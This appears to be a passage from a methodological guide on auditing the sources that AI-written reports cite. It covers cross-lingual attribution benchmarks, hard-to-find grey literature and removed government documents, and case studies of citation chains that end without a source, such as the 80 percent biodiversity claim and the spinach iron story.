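*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test. Its dataset, XOR-AttriQA, has about 10,000 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. A system called CORA answered questions using Wikipedia passages in any language, and three raters judged whether each passage supported the answer. Among the answers that exactly matched the reference answer, 7 percent in Telugu and 47 percent in Japanese were not supported by any passage CORA had read.

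Raters judged examples in the language of the question and, separately, in English after machine translation. The two sets of judgments differed for 4.1 to 10.5 percent of examples, and a manual review found no differences caused by translation errors. Some came from how raters interpreted the question. English-speaking raters accepted a passage about the 50 states as support for the answer that the United States contains 50 "countries", but Telugu-speaking raters did not.

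Muller and colleagues also tested automated judges. Translating everything into English and checking whether the passage contained the answer was right for 84 to 92 percent of examples, depending on the language. A version of the language model PaLM 2 trained on 250 of the examples was right for 92 to 96 percent. Word-for-word comparison with the reference also rejected some correct answers, such as one that used "crore", a South Asian unit, where the reference had "ten million".

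This was a fairly easy test of translation, because the answers were short and no more than 4 percent of them in any language depended on an English passage alone. A claim about wells that includes a season, a region and a hedge has more details that a translator could lose.

Later tests use whole reports. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a pilot with Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, which the organisers followed with a larger task called RAGTIME. In that task, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote English reports from about four million news stories, a million each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. People who could read the language of each cited story judged whether it fully supported the sentence that cited it, and partial support didn't count.

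An assignment error left 7,961 of the 25,032 judgments undone, so the organisers used GPT-5 Mini for those. On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the human judgments matched 81.5 percent of the model's "supported" verdicts, and the model identified 81.4 percent of the sentences people had judged supported. An auditor using such a verifier can therefore expect nearly one in five of its "supported" verdicts to be wrong on similar material. Model error doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the organisers agreed with the human judges about as often when they checked a small sample themselves.

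Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, measured how much less accurate citations become when only the language of the evidence changes. They kept 830 research questions in English and used GPT-5.4 to translate most of the documents containing the evidence, so that each question's evidence was in one of 12 languages, including English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest agent tested, got 85.8 percent of its citations right with the original documents and 70.8 percent with the translated ones.

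Some tests don't include sources in languages other than English. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a task in which systems match social media claims in English, German and French to scientific papers, but all the papers are in English. A high score on this task wouldn't show that a verifier can trace an English claim to a German report.

### Has machine translation removed the barrier?

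Current models translate so well that the major European languages are hardly a barrier once the model has the right text. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, all the documents it needed. It answered 97.1 percent of the questions correctly with French documents, 94.2 percent with German ones and 92.9 percent with English ones, but only 73.9 percent with Japanese ones. Each language had a different set of about 70 questions, so a gap of a few points means little, but the gap for Japanese is too large to dismiss.

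Finding the text is a bigger problem. When the same model had to search for its evidence, it answered 42.9 percent of the questions correctly with English documents, 27.5 percent with German and 4.3 percent with Japanese.

In a more controlled test of reading, models scored lower even in Portuguese, a widely spoken language. For *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages, using professional human translations, and always asked for answers in English. On the more complex questions, the models scored 0.456 with English passages and 0.395 with Portuguese. Across the 16 other languages, the average loss was 0.078, or about 17 percent of the English score.

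The score counts words that an answer shares with an English reference answer. A model that has just read the English passage can reuse its wording, so part of the loss may reflect differences in wording rather than understanding. However, people who compared answers without knowing which language each passage was in preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 61.6 percent of the cases where they had a preference. The largest losses came on questions about facts stated in the text or spread across it, which are close to what a verifier has to find.

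For languages with less digital text, most of the extra difficulty is in the search. In the test by Lu and colleagues, Qwen averaged 10.9 percent when it had to find documents in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, and 18.4 percent for the better-resourced foreign languages. When it received the documents directly, the averages were 87.3 and 89.7 percent. But GPT-5.4 had translated those documents from English, and its Yoruba may be easier for another model to read than a Nigerian newspaper's. With human translations, da Silva and Eicher found larger losses for languages with fewer resources, though results were better for Swahili than for Portuguese. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for automated judges, with its main method scoring 64.7 for Amharic, 67.7 for Burmese and up to 85.5 for Spanish.

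None of these tests covers older forms of a language, so they don't show that the barrier has gone for those forms. The failures researchers have recorded with medieval Latin and Ancient Greek are mostly in reading the characters, before translation begins. Even with a perfect transcription, a familiar word can have an unfamiliar meaning. A Morgen of land was about a quarter of a hectare in Prussia and nearly a whole hectare in Hamburg, so a fluent translation could misstate an area by a factor of almost four. A specialist should confirm any reading of such sources on which the verdict depends.

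### Verdicts when the original is in another language

An auditor can fairly mark a claim "supported" when it matches a translation of the source, provided the claim is a simple fact and the verifier handles the language well. The auditor should keep the original sentence with the translation so that someone else can check any numbers, hedges and technical terms. If the AI presented its own translation as a quotation, the source can support what the quotation says but not its exact words. In the German example, the report contains the figure 31 but not "about 31 percent" or "legal limit", so the claim isn't supported as worded.

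When a claim doesn't match a translation of its source, the translator, not the AI, may have made the mistake. Someone who reads the original language should check the passage before the mismatch is counted against the AI, and the attribution is unresolved until they do.

When a search in English fails, the verifier records "not found" and notes the languages and spellings tried. The failed search is very weak evidence that a German report doesn't exist, because a search in English would often miss a real one.

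An English review that cites the German report for the 31 percent figure can support a claim that the AI attributes to the review. It can't show that the German text says the same, because the review's author may have changed "up to" to "about". Independent translations of a long German sentence rarely match word for word, so if the AI's English "quotation" from the report is identical to the review's wording, the AI probably copied it from the review or from another text that quotes the review.

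## Reports and documents outside commercial publishing

The 1987 wells report would be hard to find even in clear English print, because no publisher handled it. The agency might have printed 200 copies, mailed most of them to county offices and kept a few in a cupboard. Such documents, known as grey literature, often contain the original measurements behind a figure that books and review articles repeat.

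### Two definitions

NUSL's *Grey literature definition* describes grey literature as information that government, academics, business and industry produce in print or electronic form, outside the control of commercial publishers, "where publishing is not the primary activity of the producing body". This is the most common definition. It dates from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg and was expanded at a conference in New York in 2004.

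Schöpfel (2010), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, objected that this definition rests on the economics of print publishing, which were disappearing. The Prague definition keeps the test of who publishes but adds two main conditions. Intellectual property rights must protect the document, and it must be good enough for a library or repository to collect and preserve.

Agency reports, theses and working papers usually meet both definitions. A conference handout or an internal memorandum meets the Luxembourg definition but may fail the Prague one, because few libraries would want it. A study that a consultancy wrote for a single client might or might not meet the Prague definition. The Luxembourg definition suits an auditor better because it covers all of these documents, and an AI can cite any of them. But the Prague conditions can help an auditor decide where to look, because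 if libraries had reason to collect a report, one of them may still have it after the issuing body has lost it.

### Why verifiers miss these documents

A journal article usually has a DOI and a book an ISBN, but an agency report often has neither. Toupin, Hare and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Engagement with Marine Environmental Science Grey Literature* that reports by environmental expert groups often go unindexed because they lack standard identifiers. Even prominent reports can be missing from scholarly indexes. Research Information's *The chasm between the scholarly record and grey literature* describes nine organisations that released research to coincide with the World Economic Forum in Davos. Three of the reports attracted wide media attention, but none of the nine was available through a publisher.

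No index covers all grey literature. SIGLE, a European index, stopped taking new entries in 2005. For official reports, the nearest substitute is probably Overton, a database of policy documents. According to *Overton* (2022), a study of the database, it holds 4.5 million documents from more than 30,000 organisations but includes regional government publications for only some places. Overton collects from the web, so it would miss a 1987 report that exists only on paper.

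*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) explains how Overton follows references between documents. Overton extracts details such as the source, title and year, then looks for scholarly works in Crossref and for policy documents in its own index. It finds no match for a reference to a report that is in neither.

Matching a citation to a catalogue record is harder when the author is an organisation. One catalogue might list a state agency's report on wells under the name of the state, another under the agency's water division, and a third under the department that later absorbed the agency. The agency can also move the file when it rebuilds its website, which breaks the cited address even though the PDF is still online.

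Limited circulation also makes libraries less likely to hold a copy. Schöpfel (2010) points out in *Access to European Grey Literature* that libraries can't buy grey literature the way they buy books and journals, because no special agency or supplier sells it.

*Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) measured some of these problems in 126 literature reviews. The researchers checked 1,246 references to grey literature.

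| Result | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No web address given | 309 | 24.8% |
| Address given, but access failed | 295 | 23.7% |
| Still available at the address | 642 | 51.5% |

The web address failed in 31 percent of the references that gave one. The researchers also couldn't identify who had produced 166 of the 1,246 documents. The study counted books as grey literature, and a library may hold a book whose reference has no web address, so these figures don't show how many documents are lost. The results could be better or worse for state agency reports than for material about software.

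### One title, three figures

A report often exists in several versions with the same title. For example, an agency might have circulated a draft of a report on wells before the laboratory had finished its work, published the final version in June 1987, and corrected it a year later after finding that the laboratory had misread 12 samples.

| Version | Wells tested | Over the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
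| Draft, March 1987 | 350 | 119 | 34% |
| Final, June 1987 | 412 | 128 | 31% |
| Corrected, 1988 | 412 | 116 | 28% |

The corrected version might still have "1987" on its cover, and the agency would probably put that version on its website. If an AI says the 1987 report gives 31 percent, a verifier that opens the agency's PDF will find 28 and return "not supported", although the AI has the June figure right. Conversely, if an AI read the PDF and correctly reported 28 percent, an auditor with a library's June copy would mark it wrong. An AI that gives 34 percent has the draft's figure, so its only mistake may be failing to say that it used a draft.

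The auditor should check the cover and the last pages for words such as "draft", "revised" or "erratum", and compare the date and page count with the reference. Other documents that cite the report can also help show which version was used. The 2004 book gives 31 percent, which suggests that its author used the June version. If the auditor then finds that version, the verdict is "supported", with a note that the agency later corrected the figure to 28, since the correction matters more than the verdict to a reader who wants to know about the wells.

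An auditor should mark a mismatch "unresolved" only when there is some sign that another version of the report exists, such as a revision notice or an independent document with the AI's figure. Otherwise, the possibility of an unseen version could excuse any mismatch. If there is no such sign, a complete final report that gives a different figure is good evidence against the attribution.

### How systematic reviewers search

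A systematic review tries to find all the evidence on a question by following a written plan, so reviewers can't skip documents that the indexes miss. Godin, Stapleton and colleagues (2015), in *Applying systematic review search methods to the grey literature*, looked for guidelines on school breakfast programmes in Canada by searching grey literature databases, setting up customised Google searches, going through the websites of relevant organisations and consulting experts. Many of the documents had no abstract, so they also used executive summaries to judge relevance. They note that no "gold standard" exists for this kind of search.

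Later plans specify how far to search. *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow*, a plan for a review of farmed organic soils, sets the limit at the first 300 Google Scholar results for each English search and the first 200 in each of five other languages. It also names four archives to search and includes a template for letters to researchers. Setting a limit in advance prevents reviewers from stopping once they find what they hoped for and lets others repeat the search.

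Not every review is so careful. Of the 126 reviews in *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, only 14 used specialised databases.

An auditor's job is easier in one respect, because the AI has usually supplied a title, an organisation and a year. The auditor can therefore start with the issuing body's site, may never need to read through 300 results, and can leave much of the work to a program.

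| Step | What a program can do | What usually needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Search the issuing body's site | Try several wordings of the title and list the PDFs | Asking about reports the body never posted |
| Search repositories | Query those open to programs | Signing in where the terms exclude programs |
| Contact the authors or agency | Find an address and draft a letter | Following up a vague or mistaken reply |
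| Log each search | Record the date, place, exact words and number of results checked | Deciding whether the search was thorough enough |

*Content, implementation, and evaluation of capacity-strengthening initiatives for public and patient involvement*, a plan for a mental-health review, includes searching Overton and the libraries of the World Health Organization and the United Nations, as well as writing to people in the field for unpublished material. Writing to people is too slow for a quick automated check, but it is the step most likely to turn up a document that was never online. Programs should be better than people at logging searches, since they can record every query as they run it.

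Even with a written plan, a search may not be repeatable. *What is the impact of complex WASH interventions on gender*, a plan for a review of water and sanitation projects, lists the US Agency for International Development (USAID) website among those to search by hand. That website went offline in early 2025.

### Official documents removed in 2025 and 2026

USAID's report library, the Development Experience Clearinghouse (DEC), went offline in 2025. It held more than 155,000 documents, according to USAID's archived page *Development Experience Clearinghouse (DEC)*. Nurkic reports in *Announcing DECfinder* that the Institute for Development Impact has restored over 110,000 of them in a free service. The service requires a login, which can keep a verifier from reaching the documents.

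A second copy needs no login but is much smaller. *Before reimagining development data, remember what we've learned* (Custer, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of about 4,500 evaluations that a high-school student had downloaded for a machine-learning project. AidData, the research group that hosts the archive, publishes her 2023 query, which selected English documents, dated 2000 or later, that the DEC had labelled "Special Evaluation" or "Final Evaluation Report". An evaluation that is in French, dates from 1995 or was mislabelled would be missing, so its absence is no evidence that an AI invented it.

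The website for the National Climate Assessments, the US government's main reports on climate change, went offline in mid-2025. NASA said on 3 July that it would host all the existing reports, then dropped the plan on 14 July, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration reverses its promise to publish key climate reports online* (2025). The reports are still available through RealClimate's *National Climate Assessment links* (2025), a list compiled by climate scientists that links to official and archived copies and provides PDFs. But PBS's *Major climate change reports are removed from U.S. websites* describes an interactive atlas in the 2023 edition with county-level detail. If an AI took a county's figure from the atlas, a PDF of the report may not be enough to check it.

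The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to close its web archive on 31 December 2026. Mother Jones' *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive* (2026) reports that the archive holds tens of thousands of documents, some from the 1990s, that aren't available elsewhere. The EPA says historical information will remain in its "snapshot collections", but critics doubt that three snapshots can replace the archive. The EPA first announced the closure in 2022, under President Biden, citing the cost.

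The EPA removed about 80 pages and also cut references to human causes of climate change from pages that are still online, according to a monitoring group quoted in Context's *What one year of Trump's climate censorship reveals*. Accurate quotations from the edited pages may now look invented. The Department of Energy removed around 6,000 pages on subjects such as home insulation, but NewsX's *Did the White House Delete Thousands of Energy Conservation Webpages?* reports that the Wayback Machine had already saved many of them.

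Nobody has a reliable total for the datasets removed. The widely repeated figure of 3,000 comes from a drop in entries on data.gov, the government's data catalogue. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) calls this a poor measure, because reorganising files can move the count by thousands and one survey can account for hundreds of entries. The Federation's own tracker lists only dozens of datasets, but it counts those that the government has stopped collecting, even if the old files are still online. An auditor checking an old figure needs those files to be online, whether or not the survey is still running.

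Several groups save copies of federal material. The director of the Data Rescue Project recounts in KLCC's *Saving data, saving history. The Data Rescue Project* (2026) that librarians started it in February 2025, after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down data from a major health survey. *SciopStories for WDPD2026* (Henrik, 2026) lists copies held by SciOp, another volunteer project, including full texts from a federal education research database and a Justice Department report on domestic terrorism that the government removed. The End of Term Web Archive has saved petabytes of government web pages, but the Wayback Machine's director says in Internet Archive's *Archiving Democracy* (2026) that it has gaps.

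A complete, unaltered rescue copy can support a verdict as well as the original file can. When a disputed figure depends on a rescue copy, the auditor should compare that copy with one from a different group and check that both are the same version of the report.

### When the issuing body can't supply the text

If the agency's list of publications includes the wells report but not the file, the verdict is "exists but unread", the same as for a matching catalogue entry. The auditor should then ask the agency for the report and try libraries and rescue archives. An official listing may also have outdated information about access. For example, the data.gov entry *Development Experience Clearinghouse (DEC)*, last updated in June 2024, describes USAID's library as publicly available.

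If only a press release survives, it can show what the agency announced. When an AI writes that the agency announced a figure of 31 percent and the release gives that figure, it is fair to mark the claim "supported". When the AI attributes the figure to the report itself, the report stays marked "exists but unread", because the release may round the number, omit the season and the type of well, or predate the correction. If the release gives a different figure, that is a reason to look for another version before blaming the AI.

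If the agency has no record of the report, the verdict is "not found". How strongly this counts against the AI depends on what the agency kept and who searched for it. If the agency's complete list of numbered reports for 1987 runs from 1 to 14, a citation to number 22 is almost certainly wrong as written. The lack of a record means little for an internal memorandum, because the office may have thrown it away decades ago. A consultancy study may survive with the firm that wrote it. A search of the agency's website covers only what is online, while a records officer can also check the files of the offices that came before it. USAID has closed, so an auditor can't ask its staff, and a report missing from both rescue copies of the DEC could be one of the tens of thousands that neither copy includes.

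## Citation chains that end in no source

An auditor who can open every document may still find no evidence at the end of the citation chain. If the 2004 book in the wells example had no footnote, the only support for the 31 percent figure would be its author's assertion, however many reviews and AI reports repeated it. The auditor has to trace a claim back one document at a time to find out what supports it.

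### The backward walk

The procedure is simple enough for a program to follow.

1. Write down the claim, with its number and qualifications, and try to open the document that the AI cites.
2. If the text is out of reach, record the barrier and stop. This is an access failure.
3. Find the passage that makes the claim. If the complete document has no such passage, record that and stop.
4. Copy the passage's exact wording and any reference attached to it.
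5. If the document presents its own data for the claim, stop. This is the original source.
6. If the passage has neither data nor a reference, stop.
7. If the reference leads to a document already on the path, stop. The chain is a loop.
8. Otherwise, try to open the document in the reference and go back to step 2.

If a passage cites several references, the auditor has to trace each one. With three references per passage, tracing four steps back could mean reading 120 documents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Different chains often lead to the same document, so a program should keep a list of what it has already read.

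Copying the wording matters because claims change as authors repeat them. In the wells example, the copied passages would show which author dropped the two counties and the wet spring.

| Where the walk stops | What the auditor has learned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What someone measured | Supported or not supported, after comparing the claim with the data |
| A complete document without the claim | Someone cited the wrong document or misread it | Not supported at that link |
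| A claim with no data and no reference | This path leads to no evidence | Chain ends in no source |
| A loop | The documents on this path rely on each other | Chain ends in no source |
| An access failure | Nothing about what lies further back | Exists but unread, or not found |

Unlike the other endings, an access failure depends on who is looking. Anyone who follows the chain will find the same missing footnote or the same loop, but a person with a library card may get past a paywall that stopped a program. If the 2004 book exists only in print, a verifier that stops there and reports that the 31 percent figure has no source will be wrong, because the book cites the agency's report in a footnote.

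Human authors, like AI systems, sometimes cite an original document without naming the intermediary source that led them to it, as *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes. When several authors misread the same document in the same way, the auditor should suspect that they relied on an intermediary that none of them names.

### Eighty percent of the world's biodiversity

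For about 20 years, UN agencies, charities, journalists and scientists have repeated that 80 percent of the world's biodiversity is in the territories of Indigenous peoples. Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares, a researcher in Barcelona, wanted to use the figure in an article but could find no solid source for it, according to Mongabay's *Do Indigenous peoples really conserve 80% of the world's biodiversity* (2024).

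*A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples* (Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues, 2024), a comment in *Nature*, traces the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity is found in Indigenous Peoples' territories. A search of Google Scholar and Web of Science for combinations of "Indigenous", "80%", "biodiversity" and their variants found 348 documents that make the claim, including 186 peer-reviewed articles. None was older than 2002. The references in these documents led back to texts about other subjects.

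| Year | Document | What its author wrote | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chapter in the *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity* | Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80% of land ecoregions | Own analysis of 136 ecoregions |
| 2002 | Paper for a UN commission | Indigenous peoples "nurture 80% of the world's biodiversity" | None |
| 2005 | World Resources Institute report | Seven Philippine communities kept over 80% of their original high-biodiversity forest cover | Not traced further |
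| 2008 | World Bank report | The 80% claim | The 2005 report |
| 2009 | UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) report | The 80% claim, for "remaining" biodiversity | The 2001 chapter |

Where the citation chain ends therefore depends on which document the auditor starts from. The FAO report leads to real data, but the data describe where people live. An ecoregion counts towards the 80 percent if a single Indigenous people lives anywhere in it, which does not indicate the share of species there. The World Bank report, which probably did the most to spread the claim among academics, leads to seven communities in one country. The 2002 paper gives no reference.

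An AI's attribution of the 80 percent figure to the World Bank is "supported", because the World Bank's report gives that figure. The auditor should record separately that the report's own source doesn't contain it. A second opinion might have misled a verifier further, because the fact-checking service GigaFact had confirmed the claim. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues found only two documents that questioned it, a blog post and a footnote in a policy brief.

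The search terms they list are all English, so they could have missed an earlier text in Spanish or Portuguese. They list the 2002 document as a "dialogue paper by Indigenous People", so someone who helped write it may remember where the number came from.

### A five-sentence letter about hospital patients

A chain can also end in data that are real but can't support the claim. In 1980, Porter and Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received opioids. Other authors later cited it as evidence that opioids prescribed for chronic pain seldom cause addiction.

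In 2017, Leung and colleagues published an analysis of those citations in the same journal. Two reviewers judged how each citing author described the letter. In a *BMJ* editorial on the analysis, Becker puts the total at 608 citations. Inverse reports that 439 of them, or 72 percent, used the letter to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. Most citing authors didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. CBS News quotes one who wrote that such patients were "literally at no risk for addiction".

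The qualification is easy to omit. Even Inverse's article about this misuse summarises the letter as a finding about patients with chronic pain.

Tracing the citations back leads quickly to Porter and Jick's letter, which reports a count of patients, so the chain ends in data. Whether the letter supports the AI's claim depends on the wording. It supports the statement that Porter and Jick found little addiction among hospital inpatients, but the verdict is "not supported" if the AI writes that they found little addiction among people with chronic pain. Even for the inpatient claim the evidence is thin, because a five-sentence letter has little room to explain how addiction was identified or how long the patients were followed.

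Leung and colleagues believe that citations of the 1980 letter contributed to the opioid crisis by calming prescribers' fears, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. The timing fits, because citations rose after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. But a count of citations can't show how many doctors prescribed differently because of the letter. The journal has since published an editor's note about the letter, so auditors who look it up today have a warning that earlier readers didn't.

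### The decimal point in spinach

According to a popular story, spinach's reputation for being rich in iron comes from a misplaced decimal point. Hamblin (1981), in *Fake!*, a *British Medical Journal* article on scientific fraud, wrote that researchers in the 1890s made this mistake and so overestimated the iron tenfold, and that German chemists discovered it in the 1930s.

In *Academic urban legends*, Rekdal (2014) traced the story from a 1995 article back to Hamblin, where the citations ended. Hamblin gave no reference for the story and didn't name the researchers or the chemists. He listed publications he had drawn on, but none is evidently about spinach. Many entries give only an author, journal, year and page, so an auditor would have to open each one to check that it doesn't contain the story.

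Rekdal finds other explanations for the high nineteenth-century figures more convincing. The samples may have picked up iron during the analysis, or someone may have confused dried spinach with fresh. Drying removes the water, so dried spinach contains much more iron than the same weight of fresh spinach.

If an AI says that a misplaced decimal point exaggerated the iron content of spinach and cites Hamblin, the attribution is "supported", because Hamblin wrote exactly that. But tracing the story back from his article leads to no source. Readers probably trusted the story more because it was itself a correction. Mielewczik and Moll note in *Spinach in Blunderland* that it appears in many versions across numerous books and journals.

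A later paper, *The wrong old narrative*, traces the story to the researcher Arnold E. Bender in the 1970s, before Hamblin. It also identifies a decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article about the iron in dried peas and beans, and suggests that Bender misremembered which vegetable the error involved. This is a guess, because nobody can check what Bender remembered. But anyone who had declared after Rekdal's article that no such decimal error existed would have claimed too much.

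### A figure that came back to its author

The best-known kind of citation loop involves Wikipedia. An editor adds a statement without a reference, a journalist copies it, and another editor cites the journalist's article as its source. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages, so an auditor can usually check whether the statement was there before the journalist's article came out.

Loops in the scientific literature can be harder to see. Many authors state that lichens dominate about 8 percent of the Earth's land. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) could explain the number's origin in *Scientific telephone* because Larson had helped to start it.

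In 1974, when Larson was a graduate student in Canada, the prominent lichen researcher Vernon Ahmadjian mentioned the figure in a seminar. No one asked where he had got it. Larson repeated it at a conference in 1986, and the proceedings, which were not peer-reviewed, published it in 1987 without citing Ahmadjian. In 1995, Ahmadjian published the figure in the journal *BioScience* and credited it to Larson, evidently unaware that Larson had got it from him.

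An auditor working from the documents alone wouldn't find this loop. Ahmadjian's 1995 letter leads to Larson's 1987 article, which has no reference, so the trail ends in an unsupported assertion. A spoken remark closes the loop, and the evidence for it is Larson's memory of a seminar 50 years earlier. Ahmadjian may have had some basis for the number in 1974, although Drotos and colleagues treat it as conjecture.

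The lichen figure turned up in 76 peer-reviewed articles. Larson is credited in 35 and Ahmadjian in 32, which makes it look as if two experts had reached the same estimate. Some of the other articles cite a later author, so an auditor has to go through two to four documents to reach Larson or Ahmadjian. At least 18 articles replaced "dominated" with another idea, such as how much ground lichens cover, and 17 changed the number to another value between 6 and 10 percent or to a range.

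### How citations multiply without new data

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured how repetition builds belief in a medical claim. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, β amyloid (a protein known from Alzheimer's disease) builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim and mapped the 675 citations they made to one another about it.

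He then counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found 220,553 that supported the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold.

A small example shows why paths grow so much faster than evidence. Imagine one experiment and a series of reviews, each of which cites the experiment and every earlier review. The first review has one path to the experiment. The second has two, one direct and one through the first review. The number doubles each time, so the nth review has

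2^(n − 1)

paths. Ten reviews produce 55 citations and 1,023 paths, all of them leading to the same experiment.

Real networks are less regular, but Greenberg found a similar concentration in one. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95 percent of all paths, compared with 8 percent for four papers chosen at random. The four experimental papers with the most authority in the network also came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

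Six other experimental papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories studied 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to experimental papers, and these six received 6 percent.

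Some authors also misreported what they cited. Three papers cited one of the unfavourable studies as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. On the narrower question of whether β amyloid appears before other damage, later authors turned a possibility raised in the cited paper into a fact. Of 37 citations on that point, nine were to papers that didn't address it.

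Greenberg's study shows a weakness in tracing a claim back through its citations. An auditor who did this would pass through the same few reviews, reach real experiments and probably mark the claim "supported". This method can't find a contrary study that no paper along the path cites, so the auditor has to search for the subject separately.

Greenberg studied belief in the claim and ran no experiments to test it. He also examined only one claim, but *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on removing secondary tumours from the lung. In the network of 51 follow-up studies and the papers they cited, a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations.

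### References that AI invents and people cite

A chain can also lead to a document that never existed. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 references whose titles had no close match, and 16 people spent about a month looking for them by hand. They found no trace of 603, which appeared in 486 papers. Another 136 were real papers cited with wrong details.

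AI didn't invent all of these. A 2022 conference paper published before ChatGPT cited one of the 603, a supposed 2021 paper called "Heimdallr". The share of papers with at least one untraceable or wrong reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. At the earlier rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had such a reference, but about 235 did. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge the timing doesn't prove it.

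One paper describes the spread of fabricated references in four stages. A model writes a convincing reference, a researcher copies it, reviewers miss it, and other researchers copy it from the published paper. A survey of 94 researchers, reported in the same paper, makes the middle two stages plausible. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 13 said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. The paper also states that participants who used AI inserted more invalid references, but a survey of self-reported habits couldn't have measured that.

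The evidence for the last stage is weaker. The most common invalid reference, which appears in 16 papers, gives the wrong title for a real paper on a method called AugMix. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, supplies this wrong title, so the error in many of the 16 papers may have come from there rather than from another of the papers.

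Another reference, to a 2018 paper on detecting tampered computer chips, can't be traced. The same group of researchers keeps citing it, but the volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records. Xu and colleagues suspect that it refers to an internal or restricted document. Their examples of repeated citation therefore include a mislabelled paper and an untraceable one, but no paper that an AI was shown to have invented.

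Google Scholar has an entry for the chip paper, but the service created it from other papers' references. An invented reference could get an entry the same way, so the entry is not evidence that the paper exists. The citation trail therefore ends in "not found".

### Many pages, one assertion

One way an AI can pick up an unsupported claim is through training. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so a sentence that appears in hundreds of documents becomes a likely answer. Training gives the model no sign that most of those documents copied the sentence from a few others. Before 2024, the text available for training probably contained hundreds of copies of the 80 percent claim and hardly any objections to it.

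When an AI searches the web for a claim, it gets the pages that best match its query, and pages that repeat the claim match well. If five of them agree, the AI may present the claim as well established.

Five pages that state the same figure are stronger evidence for it if their authors worked independently. Suppose a page is four times as likely to state the figure if it is true as if it is false. Five independent pages would multiply the odds that the figure is true by 4^5, or 1,024. If four of the authors copied the fifth, the five pages together would multiply the odds by only four.

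A verifier should therefore group pages by origin before counting them. Shared mistakes help identify a common origin, since 16 papers that give the same wrong title for the AugMix paper almost certainly got it from one source. Differences are less informative. Five pages that put lichen cover at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 percent would look like separate estimates averaging 8, but all five could go back to Ahmadjian's seminar.

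Ordinary web pages seldom give the references an auditor needs to trace a claim to its source. Drotos and colleagues found the lichen figure in 37 popular articles, websites and other media, and only three gave a source. An auditor who starts from one of the other 34 has no citation to follow, but can still search by date for the earliest document that contains the exact figure, which is how Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues got back to 2002.

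*Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors link each claim to the data and methods behind it, so that a program could follow the links without interpreting the prose. This would help only with papers that use the format, and most chains end in older documents that don't.

AI may also lengthen the chains. Xu and colleagues warn that future models could learn invented references from published papers and reproduce them, though they didn't test this. Even without training on it, a model can find another model's report through a web search once the report is posted online. Corrections spread the same way. An AI that searches for the 80 percent claim now may find the *Nature* comment, but few unsupported figures have been traced by 13 people, as that one was.

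### What "no basis found" means

When every citation path ends in an unsupported assertion, a loop or a document about something else, the auditor can conclude only that they found no basis for the claim along the paths traced. The claim may still be true, because someone may have made the measurement and never published it, or published it in a source that none of the traced documents cite.

Writers can easily slip from saying that there is no evidence for a claim to saying that it is false. In its account of Rekdal's work, Inside Higher Ed first says that the decimal error didn't occur, then corrects this to say that there is no evidence of it. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* concludes that Stewart, a former US surgeon general, never promoted the idea that medicine had finished with infectious diseases. People who credited him with the idea had relied on memories of a speech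 and never identified a transcript. A missing transcript alone would show only that nobody has proved he said it. A researcher would need positive evidence to conclude that he never did, such as speeches from the time in which he took a different view.

Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues call the 80 percent claim "wrong" for a reason that doesn't depend on their trace. They argue that nobody can divide biodiversity into units, count them and map them across the world, and that millions of species are still undescribed. If they are right, a figure of 40 percent would be equally wrong. Their search supports the more modest wording of the published headline, that the claim has "no basis". Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, accepts the research but considers even that headline "very unhelpful". An auditor who reports such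 a result should state which figure lacks a basis, because other evidence for the importance of Indigenous lands is strong. One analysis found that these lands include at least 37 percent of the world's remaining natural land.

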